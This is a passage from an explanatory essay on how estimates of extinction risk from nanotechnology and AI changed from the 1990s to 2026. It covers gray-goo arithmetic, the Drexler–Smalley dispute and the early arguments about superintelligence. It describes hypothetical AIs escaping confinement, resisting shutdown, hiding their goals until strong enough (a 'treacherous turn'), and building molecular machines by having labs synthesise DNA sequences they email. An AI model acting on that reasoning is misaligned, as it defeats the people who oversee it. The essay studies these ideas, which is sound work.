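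Joy's evidence about timing was weaker. He had worried about nanotechnology in the 1980s, then relaxed after physicists persuaded him that it might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 a physicist told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules act as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough needed for assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. But a molecular switch is far from a machine that can build things, let alone one that can copy itself. No one had built an assembler by 2020.

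The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, thought relinquishment was hopeless. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes a stronger objection: a ban would make the world more dangerous, because it would not stop the research everywhere and would mostly slow down the responsible groups that might develop defences.

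*Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) credits Joy's essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research, which alarmed scientists whose work had nothing to do with replicators.

### Six days to consume the biosphere

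The fear of gray goo comes largely from the arithmetic of doubling. Suppose that one kilogram of replicators doubles every 10,000 seconds. After $n$ doublings, their mass in kilograms is

$$M = 2^n$$

Fifty doublings take 500,000 seconds, or just under six days, and bring the mass to about $1.1\times10^{15}$ kg. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gives the total mass of all living things as about $5\times10^{15}$ kg, including about $1.1\times10^{15}$ kg of carbon. Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, used "ecophagy" to mean the eating of an ecosystem.

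The starting mass matters much less than the doubling time. Freitas thought the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms, and starting with one of these would add 59 doublings, or about a week. Drexler, in a passage from *Engines of Creation* quoted in Singularity Weblog's *Our Grey Goo Future*, imagined replicators that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds and outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

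Bacteria show why this arithmetic proves little. The fastest divide every 15 to 20 minutes, so by that reasoning the descendants of a single cell should outweigh all life on Earth within two days, but they run out of food and suitable conditions first. Replicators would also face limits, which Freitas tried to calculate.

Some limits on how fast replicators could spread turned out to be weak. Replicators carried by the wind at 10 metres per second would need about 30 days to spread around the world from a single point, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to six hours. A shortage of chemical elements would slow them down more. The designs Freitas examined needed far more sulphur than living things or rocks contain, which could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a different design might need less.

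Heat was a much harder limit. Building things out of molecules releases energy, and the Earth can only get rid of that energy by radiating it into space. A hotter surface radiates faster, so for any given temperature there is a shortest possible time for the final doubling:

$$t = \frac{E}{4\pi R^2\varepsilon\sigma T^4 - P}$$

Here $E$ is the heat released, $R$ is the radius of the Earth, $T$ is the surface temperature and $P$ is the power arriving from the Sun. The constants $\varepsilon$ and $\sigma$ describe how well a warm surface radiates. Freitas assumed 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram, or about $5\times10^{23}$ joules for the whole biosphere. A planet 4°C warmer would radiate about $10^{16}$ watts more than it received. Dividing the heat by this excess power gives $5\times10^7$ seconds, or about 20 months.

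The six-day scenario leaves out heat. Its last doubling takes only 10,000 seconds, and to shed the heat produced in that time, the Earth's surface would have to be hotter than 1,000 kelvin (more than 700°C). Wood and paper catch fire at around 500 kelvin, so the replicators' food would burn before they could consume it. If replicators could copy themselves every 100 seconds but had to keep the surface below 300 kelvin (27°C), heat would end their exponential growth when they weighed only 0.001% as much as the biosphere. The remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months.

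Replicators could avoid overheating the planet by working slowly, but according to Freitas, new growth might replace what they ate if they worked too slowly. He estimated the threshold at somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the biosphere a year.

Much of the reassurance depends on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had argued that much more efficient chemistry might in theory release only a thousandth as much heat, so the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the world's water. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and pointed out that living things, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules to fix each kilogram of carbon. That makes 100 a reasonable guess for early machines, though not a physical limit. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to a mailing list in May 2000, the programmer Hal Finney thanked Freitas for bringing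 hard numbers to a debate full of generalities, but still had "a number of concerns".

The heat limit, if it holds, gives people time to notice the replicators but doesn't stop them, so people would still need a way to fight back. Freitas recommended constant infrared monitoring from satellites and a long-term programme to develop defensive nanorobots. Bostrom worried about the period before such defences exist.

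Some of Freitas's other scenarios leave much less time to respond. In one calculation, airborne replicators that run on sunlight and take their carbon from carbon dioxide block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. If people noticed the replicators only at the 1% point, they would have about three and a half hours to act. Freitas proposed sweeping the air with a net of microscopic fibres carried by defensive robots launched from a million sites. People would need to have built the net, robots and launch sites beforehand.

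Deliberate attacks would be even harder to defend against. An attacker could let replicators multiply quietly, then switch them from copying to killing. They would not need to eat the biosphere, so the heat limit would offer less protection. Freitas thought defenders would have several advantages while the replicators were multiplying, but that only advance preparation would remain fully effective once the killing began. Defenders would need around $10^{21}$ monitoring robots to check every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Freitas's analysis is therefore good evidence against a sudden accident, which he already considered highly unlikely, but much weaker evidence against the misuse that Bostrom ranked first.

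### The dispute with Smalley

The best-known scientific attack on Drexler's proposal came from Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. Reading *Engines of Creation* had first drawn Smalley into the field, and by 2003 he was a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology programme. He thought assemblers were physically impossible and feared that talk of their dangers would reduce public support for the field. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between the two men.

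Smalley argued in 2001 that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in such a small space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that assemblers would have no such fingers. They would position whole molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms within each molecule would hold one another in place.

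Smalley then used the comparison with enzymes against Drexler, arguing that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel, silicon crystals or anything that water destroys. An assembler that needed enzymes could therefore make little beyond the materials of living things, and Drexler had to explain what chemistry an assembler without them would use.

Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the right molecules together at the right angle and keep the wrong ones apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley doubted that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably this way. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but rarely the one you want. He took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an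 implicit admission that the idea could not work.

Smalley's first objection was about a machine that Drexler had not proposed. His later question, about which reactions would work, was much better. Drexler answered it with theory and parallels from existing chemistry, but not with an experiment that showed a working assembler. The lack of a demonstration in 2003 did not prove that one was impossible. The New Atlantis (2004) concluded that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy later interviewed people including scientists who doubted parts of Drexler's proposal, and none of them suggested that the exchange had settled the question.

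### The retreat from gray goo

In June 2004, Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Foresight Institute's news release *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) promoted the paper as an answer to the "overactive fear" of gray goo. According to another news release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the paper's main point was that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. A factory fixed to a desk can build a second factory when its owner tells it to, without being able to survive in the wild.

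Headlines exaggerated this retreat. Drexler still thought runaway replicators were theoretically possible, and both he and Phoenix thought other dangers from the technology were more likely and would come sooner. The paper mostly weakened the case for fearing accidental gray goo, which Bostrom had ranked sixth. It did little to weaken the case for fearing deliberate misuse, since an owner who can order a second factory can also order weapons.

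But gray goo was what most people knew about the dangers of nanotechnology. When the idea's best-known source told them to worry less about it, many may have stopped worrying about the other dangers too.

### Two official reviews and the public money

Two official reviews, both summarised by Open Philanthropy, soon gave governments little reason to treat Drexler's proposal as urgent. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in the peer-reviewed literature, and no interest in them from mainstream scientists or industry. Only two pages of their report dealt with the subject, and these cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. The pages seemed to be about the roaming assemblers of 1986, so it is unclear how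 much of the criticism applies to the later factories.

The US National Academies reached a more careful verdict in 2006, after Congress asked for a review of the national nanotechnology programme. Their committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but thought nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient the systems he proposed would be, or which reactions they could perform. It recommended funding experiments to test the ideas.

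By then governments were spending heavily on nanotechnology, but mostly on kinds other than the atomically precise manufacturing Drexler envisioned. According to The New Atlantis, many American lawmakers had his vision in mind when they supported the field, while the industry had much more modest aims. The US programme's 2015 budget was more than $1.5 billion, yet Open Philanthropy found no focused effort anywhere to develop atomically precise manufacturing.

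Concern about safety shifted in the same direction as funding. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes a broad consensus on only one issue, the need to study how nanoparticles affect health and the environment. Companies were already making these particles, and regulators could test whether they were toxic. A toxic particle can seriously harm people who inhale it, but it is nowhere near an extinction risk, so what people had come to mean by "the risks of nanotechnology" didn't belong on Bostrom's list.

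### Slow progress in the laboratory

In 1989, researchers at IBM spelled the company's name by moving single atoms with a scanning probe microscope, which uses a very sharp tip to detect and push atoms on a surface. This looked like a first step towards Drexler's machines, but the technique improved little over the next three decades.

Around 2010, researchers tried to build structures atom by atom from diamond, which was attractive for its strength and stability. They stalled at the very early step of placing two carbon atoms on a carbon surface, because they could not get reliable images of the diamond surface. No major attempt seems to have followed.

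This setback is evidence that one route is difficult, but Drexler prefers another, which starts with proteins or DNA that fold themselves into useful shapes in water. Engineers would use these soft machines to build stiffer ones, and eventually nanofactories. Researchers have made a lot of progress with proteins and DNA, but the later steps remain speculative. The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out on specific technical grounds.

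Drexler and Jones also disagreed about why progress was slow. Drexler blamed widespread misunderstandings, which discouraged the coordinated engineering effort the work would need. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science was very hard. Slow progress is a better guide to future progress if Jones was right, because on Drexler's account it mostly shows that few people tried.

### What Open Philanthropy found in 2015

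Open Philanthropy examined nanotechnology in 2015 to decide whether it deserved more study. Its investigator, Nick Beckstead, interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone. Beckstead had worked with Drexler at Oxford and acknowledged that the review relied heavily on Drexler's perspective because so few other people had worked on the subject.

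He found no generally accepted proof or refutation of the feasibility of atomically precise manufacturing. The people he interviewed mostly thought that some form of it was possible in principle, but disagreed about which form and how soon. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a dangerous version might be possible within a decade if funders invested heavily and researchers agreed on a route. The other three expected it later.

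They agreed much more about gray goo. Drexler told Beckstead that it could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design it deliberately. Phoenix thought someone would probably try eventually, but considered other weapons more pressing. Marblestone expected gray goo to be at least decades away, since it would require machines that could copy themselves and feed on a wide range of materials.

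The most important finding for funders was that the interviewees thought close observers of the field were extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed the technology in secret. Open Philanthropy listed the length of that warning as a question for further study. But if warning is likely, a funder can reasonably wait, even if the technology would be extremely dangerous. Nanotechnology could therefore drop down a list of priorities without anyone deciding that it was less likely to cause extinction eventually.

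In 2022, a researcher with a relevant doctorate and about nine months of full-time work on the subject gave rough estimates for advanced nanotechnology, calling the figures "very made up". The researcher put the chance that it is possible at all between 20% and 70%, and the median arrival date, if it is possible, around 2110. The researcher also gave a 1–2% chance that it would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did), and guessed that science had made about a tenth of the progress needed in 35 years.

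If the technology is possible, a median arrival date of 2110 implies a little less than an even chance that it arrives by 2100. Allowing for the chance that it isn't possible lowers the overall probability to at most 10–35%. The Oxford participants in 2008 had put extinction from nanotechnological weapons by 2100 at 5%. For both estimates to be right, between one in seven and one in two of the futures in which the technology arrives by 2100 would have to end in extinction. That seems high, but it isn't absurd for someone who accepts Bostrom's argument about attack and defence. The 2022 figures make a disaster in the next few decades look unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about the rest of the century.

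### Why it disappeared

Slow technical progress explains a good part of the decline. Joy expected a breakthrough by about 2020. As the years passed without one, a forecaster who agreed with him would have had to lower any estimate with a deadline. This reasoning applies less well to Bostrom's 2002 list, which had no deadline. A weapon that arrives in 2150 instead of 2050 can still cause extinction, although people would have longer to prepare.

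The loss of scientific standing came before the fall in the rankings. Smalley's attack and the two official reviews had all appeared by 2006, but participants at the Oxford conference still ranked nanotechnology joint first in 2008. That year, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković included a chapter on nanotechnology by Phoenix and Mike Treder in their book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. People who studied existential risk were evidently not relying on the Royal Society's judgment. They may have had good reason, since neither review had shown that the machines were impossible.

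The field's loss of standing could still have harmed it more slowly. Open Philanthropy heard that many academics who study responsible innovation treat the dispute between Drexler and Smalley as a warning against spending time on technologies of the distant future. Young scientists had little reason to build a career on the subject, and funders had little reason to support it. If the loss of standing caused some of the technical stall, the stall is weaker evidence that the technology cannot work.

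A third explanation is that attention moved to AI. The timing fits, since discussion of nanotechnology declined after about 2010, as interest in AI was growing. This would explain the decline even if nobody had changed their mind about nanotechnology. One existential risk researcher later remarked that the few public estimates available still suggested nanotechnology might be among the largest risks, and that there had been relatively little public discussion of why people had shifted their focus. If new evidence had caused the shift, somebody would probably have written down what it was and how far it had lowered their estimate. The low figure in the Global Challenges report of 2015 doesn't show that anyone had lowered their estimate, because it came from a different method.

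The silence also has an innocent explanation, which is that people rarely announce that they have stopped worrying about something that hasn't arrived. Slow progress gave people a reason to turn away from nanotechnology, and AI drew their attention. The available evidence can't show how much each contributed, but slow progress alone would not explain why a danger with such high published estimates vanished almost completely.

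Part of the risk may also now be counted under AI. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament listed self-replicating nanobots among the ways an AI might kill everyone. A superintelligence could perhaps solve the engineering problems that human researchers could not, and use the results as a weapon. Anyone who expects this will classify the catastrophe as an AI risk, even if nanotechnology is the direct cause of death.

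The 2022 estimate put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 16%, the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at 50%, and the chance that it would follow by 2040, given both, at 40%. Multiplying these gives about a 3% chance of nanotechnology that follows transformative AI, compared with 1–2% for nanotechnology that arrives without it. About two-thirds of the estimated chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 therefore came from futures in which AI arrives first.

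That calculation predates ChatGPT, and its result depends heavily on the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2040. Raising that chance from 16% to 50%, with the other numbers unchanged, raises the result from 3% to 10%. AI that isn't transformative could also speed up the development of nanotechnology. Programs that predict how proteins fold already help with the early steps of Drexler's preferred route.

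## How AI moved up the lists before modern AI systems existed

AI caught up with nanotechnology in the Oxford survey of 2008, four years before the first famous successes of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data). AI programs at the time could play chess and recommend books, and few people feared them. People who came to fear AI between 1993 and 2014 relied mostly on trends in computer hardware and on arguments about how a machine much more intelligent than its makers would behave.

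### Forecasts from computing power

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

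His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. Forecasters estimated the computing power of a human brain, then extended the hardware trend to find when machines would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, because engineers could estimate how much computing its work required. In a 1998 version of the calculation, he put this at about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain was about 100,000 times larger, which gave $10^{14}$ instructions per second, and Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that in the 2020s. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection. That gave $2\times10^{16}$ calculations per second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach around 2020.

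These estimates differ by a factor of 200, but computers that double in speed every 18 months would cover that gap in less than 12 years. Vinge described a similar disagreement at a 1992 workshop, where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain and others thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. At the same rate of doubling, those gaps would take about 15 and 50 years to close. People who trusted the trend could therefore expect machines to match the brain by the middle of the twenty-first century, even if their estimates of its computing power were far off.

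Vinge expected that developing the software for a machine mind would involve many false starts and require hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. He also accepted that the singularity (his word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence) might never happen if critics such as the philosopher John Searle were right about the limits of machines.

Kurzweil's earlier successes made his forecasts more persuasive. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. A correct forecast about one game is weak evidence about general intelligence. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction until he heard Kurzweil describe them as a near-term possibility.

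The hardware trend suggested when superhuman machines might arrive, but not whether they would be dangerous. Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines, physically or with rules, and safely use what they produced. Vinge disagreed. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would seem like about half a minute to the captors, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer to build more dangerous ones. He named human extinction as a possible result but gave no probability.

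### A harmful goal without malice

In 2002, Bostrom gave a more specific account of what could go wrong when he ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden extinction scenarios. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

The machine in this story causes harm without malfunctioning or hating anyone, because its makers mistakenly turned a subgoal, something they wanted for the sake of other things, into its highest goal. More computing power helps with the problem, and nothing in the goal requires the machine to leave people alone. Bostrom explicitly assumed that the machine's intellectual advantage would give it the power to cause that harm. The example therefore shows how a mistake could be fatal, but not how likely engineers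 are to make it or how easily a clever machine could seize that much matter.

### How Yudkowsky reversed his ranking

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, did more than almost anyone else to promote concern about superintelligence, but at first he hoped it would save humanity from nanotechnology. In *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a message he wrote when he was 19, he named gray goo and a nuclear war provoked by nanotechnology as the most likely causes of extinction. He thought the best hope was a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly improve itself.

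Yudkowsky (1999) argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that the project should aim to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology". If nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space so that some people would outlive a war. In another 1999 message, quoted in the satirical forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to succeed, but he expected nanotechnological war before 2015.

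Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* that AI and nanotechnology had equal destructive power, but that "an AI can have a conscience". He later recalled reasoning as a young man that ethics requires intelligence, so a superintelligence would have to be supremely moral. On that assumption, building one quickly was the safest plan.

The case for both parts of this ranking soon weakened. In a July 2000 message titled *Re: No nanotech before AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) suggested that the first nanotechnological products might cost thousands or millions of dollars per gram and enter the economy gradually, which would make a sudden crisis less likely. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates his broader rethinking to about 2000–2003. He came to believe that a machine's intelligence would not give it good values, and that programmers would have to work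 out how to give it the right goals before they built it.

The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped found in 2000 to build a seed AI, also changed its emphasis. In October 2000 it was confident that its own AI would be friendly to humanity, according to a statement quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*. Its later aim, as stated in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines become smart enough to make themselves smarter, then find still more ways to improve. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this process in 1965.

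Yudkowsky (2008) set out the new view in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in the same book as Phoenix and Treder's chapter on nanotechnology. He warned that people easily think they understand AI much better than they do. A project could fail technically, because the AI did not work as its makers intended, or philosophically, because they had intended the wrong thing. He still thought a well-designed superintelligence could help with other dangers, but he no longer expected good design to come automatically with intelligence.

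If Yudkowsky's recollections are accurate, he changed his mind mainly because he found a mistake in his own reasoning about machines and morality. No new AI system seems to have prompted the change.

### What the arguments need in order to work

Bostrom later called the idea behind Yudkowsky's change the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, but it is false if, as some philosophers believe, every sufficiently rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them.

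Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. A superintelligence could still have excellent ones. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky mocked people for inferring what an AI will do from what it could do. It could perhaps bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that is no reason to expect a future full of them. To argue that AI was dangerous, he needed a further premise, that human values are a tiny part of the range of possible goals and that engineers will probably miss them without great care. Whether engineers would miss them depends on how they build AI, and in 2008 nobody knew how they would build a superintelligence.

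The next argument is that many different goals could make an AI dangerous. Whether an AI's goal is to prove theorems or make paperclips, it can usually do more with extra energy, materials and computing power, and it can do nothing after someone switches it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AIs would therefore tend to seek resources and protect themselves unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence", because different final goals converge on the same means.

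A simple model shows what the argument about shutdown leaves open. Suppose that continuing to run would be worth $V$ to an AI, measured by its own goal, and that being switched off would be worth nothing. If resistance succeeds with probability $q$ and costs $c$, the AI gains by resisting only when

$$qV > c$$

Many goals make $V$ positive. But a weak AI is unlikely to succeed, and an AI that has almost finished a small task has little to lose. The argument is strongest for a very capable AI that plans far ahead and has a goal it can always pursue further. The argument also assumes that the AI would not do better by bargaining with people.

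Extinction requires more than a loss of control. A disease can run out of people to infect before it reaches the last island or submarine crew. An AI could look for survivors and change its methods when they hid or fought back. In the 1999 exchange with Yudkowsky, a correspondent called den Otter argued that mindless goo could be tricked or avoided, while a superintelligence would keep inventing new ways to defeat its opponents. This difference helps explain why participants in the Oxford survey thought an AI disaster that killed a million people was far more likely than a natural pandemic of that size to kill everyone. But the AI would need a reason to hunt down the last survivors, such as taking the resources they live on or stopping them from building a rival. Otherwise it might take permanent control and leave some people alive.

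A superintelligence could also create some of the other risks on the list. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that worked out how proteins fold, emailed DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and persuaded someone to mix the vials that came back. The resulting proteins would form a primitive molecular machine, which the AI could use to build better ones. This is close to Drexler's preferred route to nanotechnology, with the AI doing the difficult engineering. The scenario is a threat only if thinking can replace most of the slow experiments that human researchers need.

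Much of the alarm also depended on how quickly AI might improve. If one AI improved itself from below human level to far above it within days, its makers would have no time to correct a mistake and no comparable AI to help them. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this online in late 2008. Hanson expected many firms to make improvements that would spread between them, so that no single machine would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, while Yudkowsky thought one might. Gradual improvement could still end badly, but people would have more chances to notice and respond.

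### Why the order of arrival mattered

According to Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, people at the institute's meetings had discussed since its first conference whether AI or nanotechnology would come first.

Bostrom argued in 2002, in a passage quoted in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, that a superintelligence could speed up work on defences and so shorten the time that dangerous replicators existed without them. Nanotechnology, he argued, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Humanity might therefore avoid a separate nanotechnology crisis if superintelligence came first and went well, but would have to survive that crisis and then face superintelligence if nanotechnology came first.

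Suppose nanotechnology would cause a catastrophe with probability $n$ if it came first. Let $a_1$ be the risk from superintelligence if it comes first, and $a_2$ the risk if it comes second. If a safe superintelligence would remove the nanotechnology risk completely, then superintelligence first is the safer order when

$$a_1 < n + (1-n)a_2$$

With invented values of 5% for $n$ and 10% for $a_2$, the right-hand side is 14.5%, so hurrying would be worthwhile only if it kept the AI risk below 14.5%. If $n$ is 60%, closer to Yudkowsky's pessimism in 1999, the limit rises to 64%. This helps explain why he wrote then that he was not "picky about what kind of Singularity" he would accept. The case for hurrying weakened as nanotechnology came to look slower and less threatening.

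Whether nanotechnology or superintelligence came first could also affect the risk from AI. In 1999 Yudkowsky hoped that tiny, extremely fast computers built with nanotechnology could run a crude seed AI by brute force and rescue humanity. By 2008 he saw abundant computing power as a danger, because it would help people build an AI they did not understand without helping them give it good goals. In 2014 Bostrom still preferred that superintelligence arrive before nanotechnology, but he added that if superintelligence arrived later, people would have more time to learn how to control it.

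The argument supports giving AI priority, but it doesn't show that AI is more likely to cause extinction. Someone could think nanotechnology is more dangerous and still work on AI first, because success with AI might solve both problems.

### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the best-known criticism of these arguments from outside the Singularity Institute. He had told GiveWell blog readers in 2010 that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides". Karnofsky (2012) explained why he still would not recommend the institute to donors.

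Karnofsky's first objection was to the institute's proposed remedy, and he accepted much of the danger. He imagined that the institute had designed an AI with goals it believed to be safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then let the AI reshape the world, because complex plans usually fail without experiments and feedback. If anything, his argument made superintelligence look more dangerous.

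His second objection challenged the assumption that an advanced AI would act on goals. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called this kind of system a "tool", as opposed to an "agent", which carries out the action it has chosen. He argued that most software worked as a tool, so people should expect the same of advanced AI. He complained that Omohundro had assumed the opposite by defining AI as a system that has goals and pursues them by acting in the world. The argument about resources and shutdown depends on that assumption.

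Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario was too specific. He argued that limited AI tools might transform the world long before general AI arrived, and that engineers might build helpfulness into machines as they made them intelligent. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool powerful enough to plan for humanity would still need a safe way to choose what to show people. If it recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people might be unable to check its reasoning. An instruction to make plans understandable, or to make users happy with them, could itself go wrong. He also pointed out that much software already acted without human approval, including stock-trading programs and the stability controls in cars, because waiting for it was too slow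 or expensive.

The reply shows that tools are not automatically safe, but not that they are as dangerous as agents, because a person can ignore a tool's bad advice. The point about speed and cost weakened Karnofsky's case more, since a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by letting it carry out its own recommendations. Karnofsky had anticipated a version of this, in which people build agents to gain power over rivals. He answered that such people would probably ignore the institute's safety theory too, so the world would need security measures to stop them.

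### *Superintelligence* and Karnofsky's change of mind

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) collected and organised the earlier arguments. It also explained why testing might not reveal a dangerous AI. A weak AI with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. Bostrom called the switch from behaving well to pursuing those goals the "treacherous turn". In terms of the model above, the AI waits until $q$ is large. This requires an AI that understands its situation and can hide its aims, and nobody had observed such an AI in 2014.

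Karnofsky later described his reaction in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. When he skimmed the book before publication, its message seemed very similar to what the institute had been saying for years, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's goals with human values was a real problem.

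The reception mattered because Karnofsky had assumed in 2012 that experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI, he came to think that most experts had either never considered the question closely or feared looking unserious. He didn't find the published criticisms of the book convincing, and he saw no AI researchers using his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 strengthened his view that the unpublished counterarguments did not exist.

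Progress in AI played a smaller part. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) made it seem easier to build agents than he had thought, and harder to see how a system reached its decisions. He had also become more favourable towards the effective altruism community, which had promoted the issue and tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. His reasons were therefore new evidence about AI, new evidence about experts and greater trust in the people making the argument. He added that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

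### Whether a good argument counts as evidence

Progress in AI cannot explain most of its rise in the rankings up to 2008. Computers became faster, but Vinge and Moravec had already assumed this in their forecasts. Those forecasts made superintelligence seem possible within a lifetime, and arguments about its goals made it seem deadly.

One reply is that a good argument is a kind of evidence because people, unlike a perfect reasoner, don't already know everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone who has never considered whether intelligence guarantees good values can learn something from a thought experiment, even though the world hasn't changed. Before the first atomic test, physicists also relied on calculation to rule out igniting the atmosphere. On this view, Yudkowsky's correction of his own mistake counts as a response to new evidence, and so does part of AI's rise up the lists.

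Unlike the physicists, who could use measured properties of nuclei and gases, people arguing about superintelligence relied on premises about machines that nobody had built. Their arguments could justify taking AI seriously, but were little help in choosing between a 1% and a 50% chance of extinction. The arguments also came from a small group who spent years looking for ways AI might go wrong, while few others put comparable effort into looking for reasons it might not. This focus affected which arguments people heard, even where the arguments were good.

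## How AI estimates changed as AI systems improved, 2012 to 2026

From 2012, people judging the risk from AI could look at working systems as well as arguments. Many of the big advances have exact dates, so we can check whether estimates rose after them. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5% in 2016 and still 5% in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, although by then they expected machines to overtake people more than a decade sooner than they had in 2016.

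### From image recognition to new mathematics

In 2012 a neural network won a contest for recognising objects in photographs by such a wide margin that researchers soon switched to deep learning. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 a few months later. Both were language models, which learn by predicting text from an enormous sample of human writing.

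In 2025 and 2026, the advances were in mathematics and in agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced a collection of mathematical results that prompted the question in the title of *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

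The intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965 now looks much less remote. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that current systems are good enough at programming, mathematics and research to make it plausible that an AI could design a better AI, which could design a better one still. AI companies are starting to pursue this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than those at universities.

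### The AI researchers' 5%

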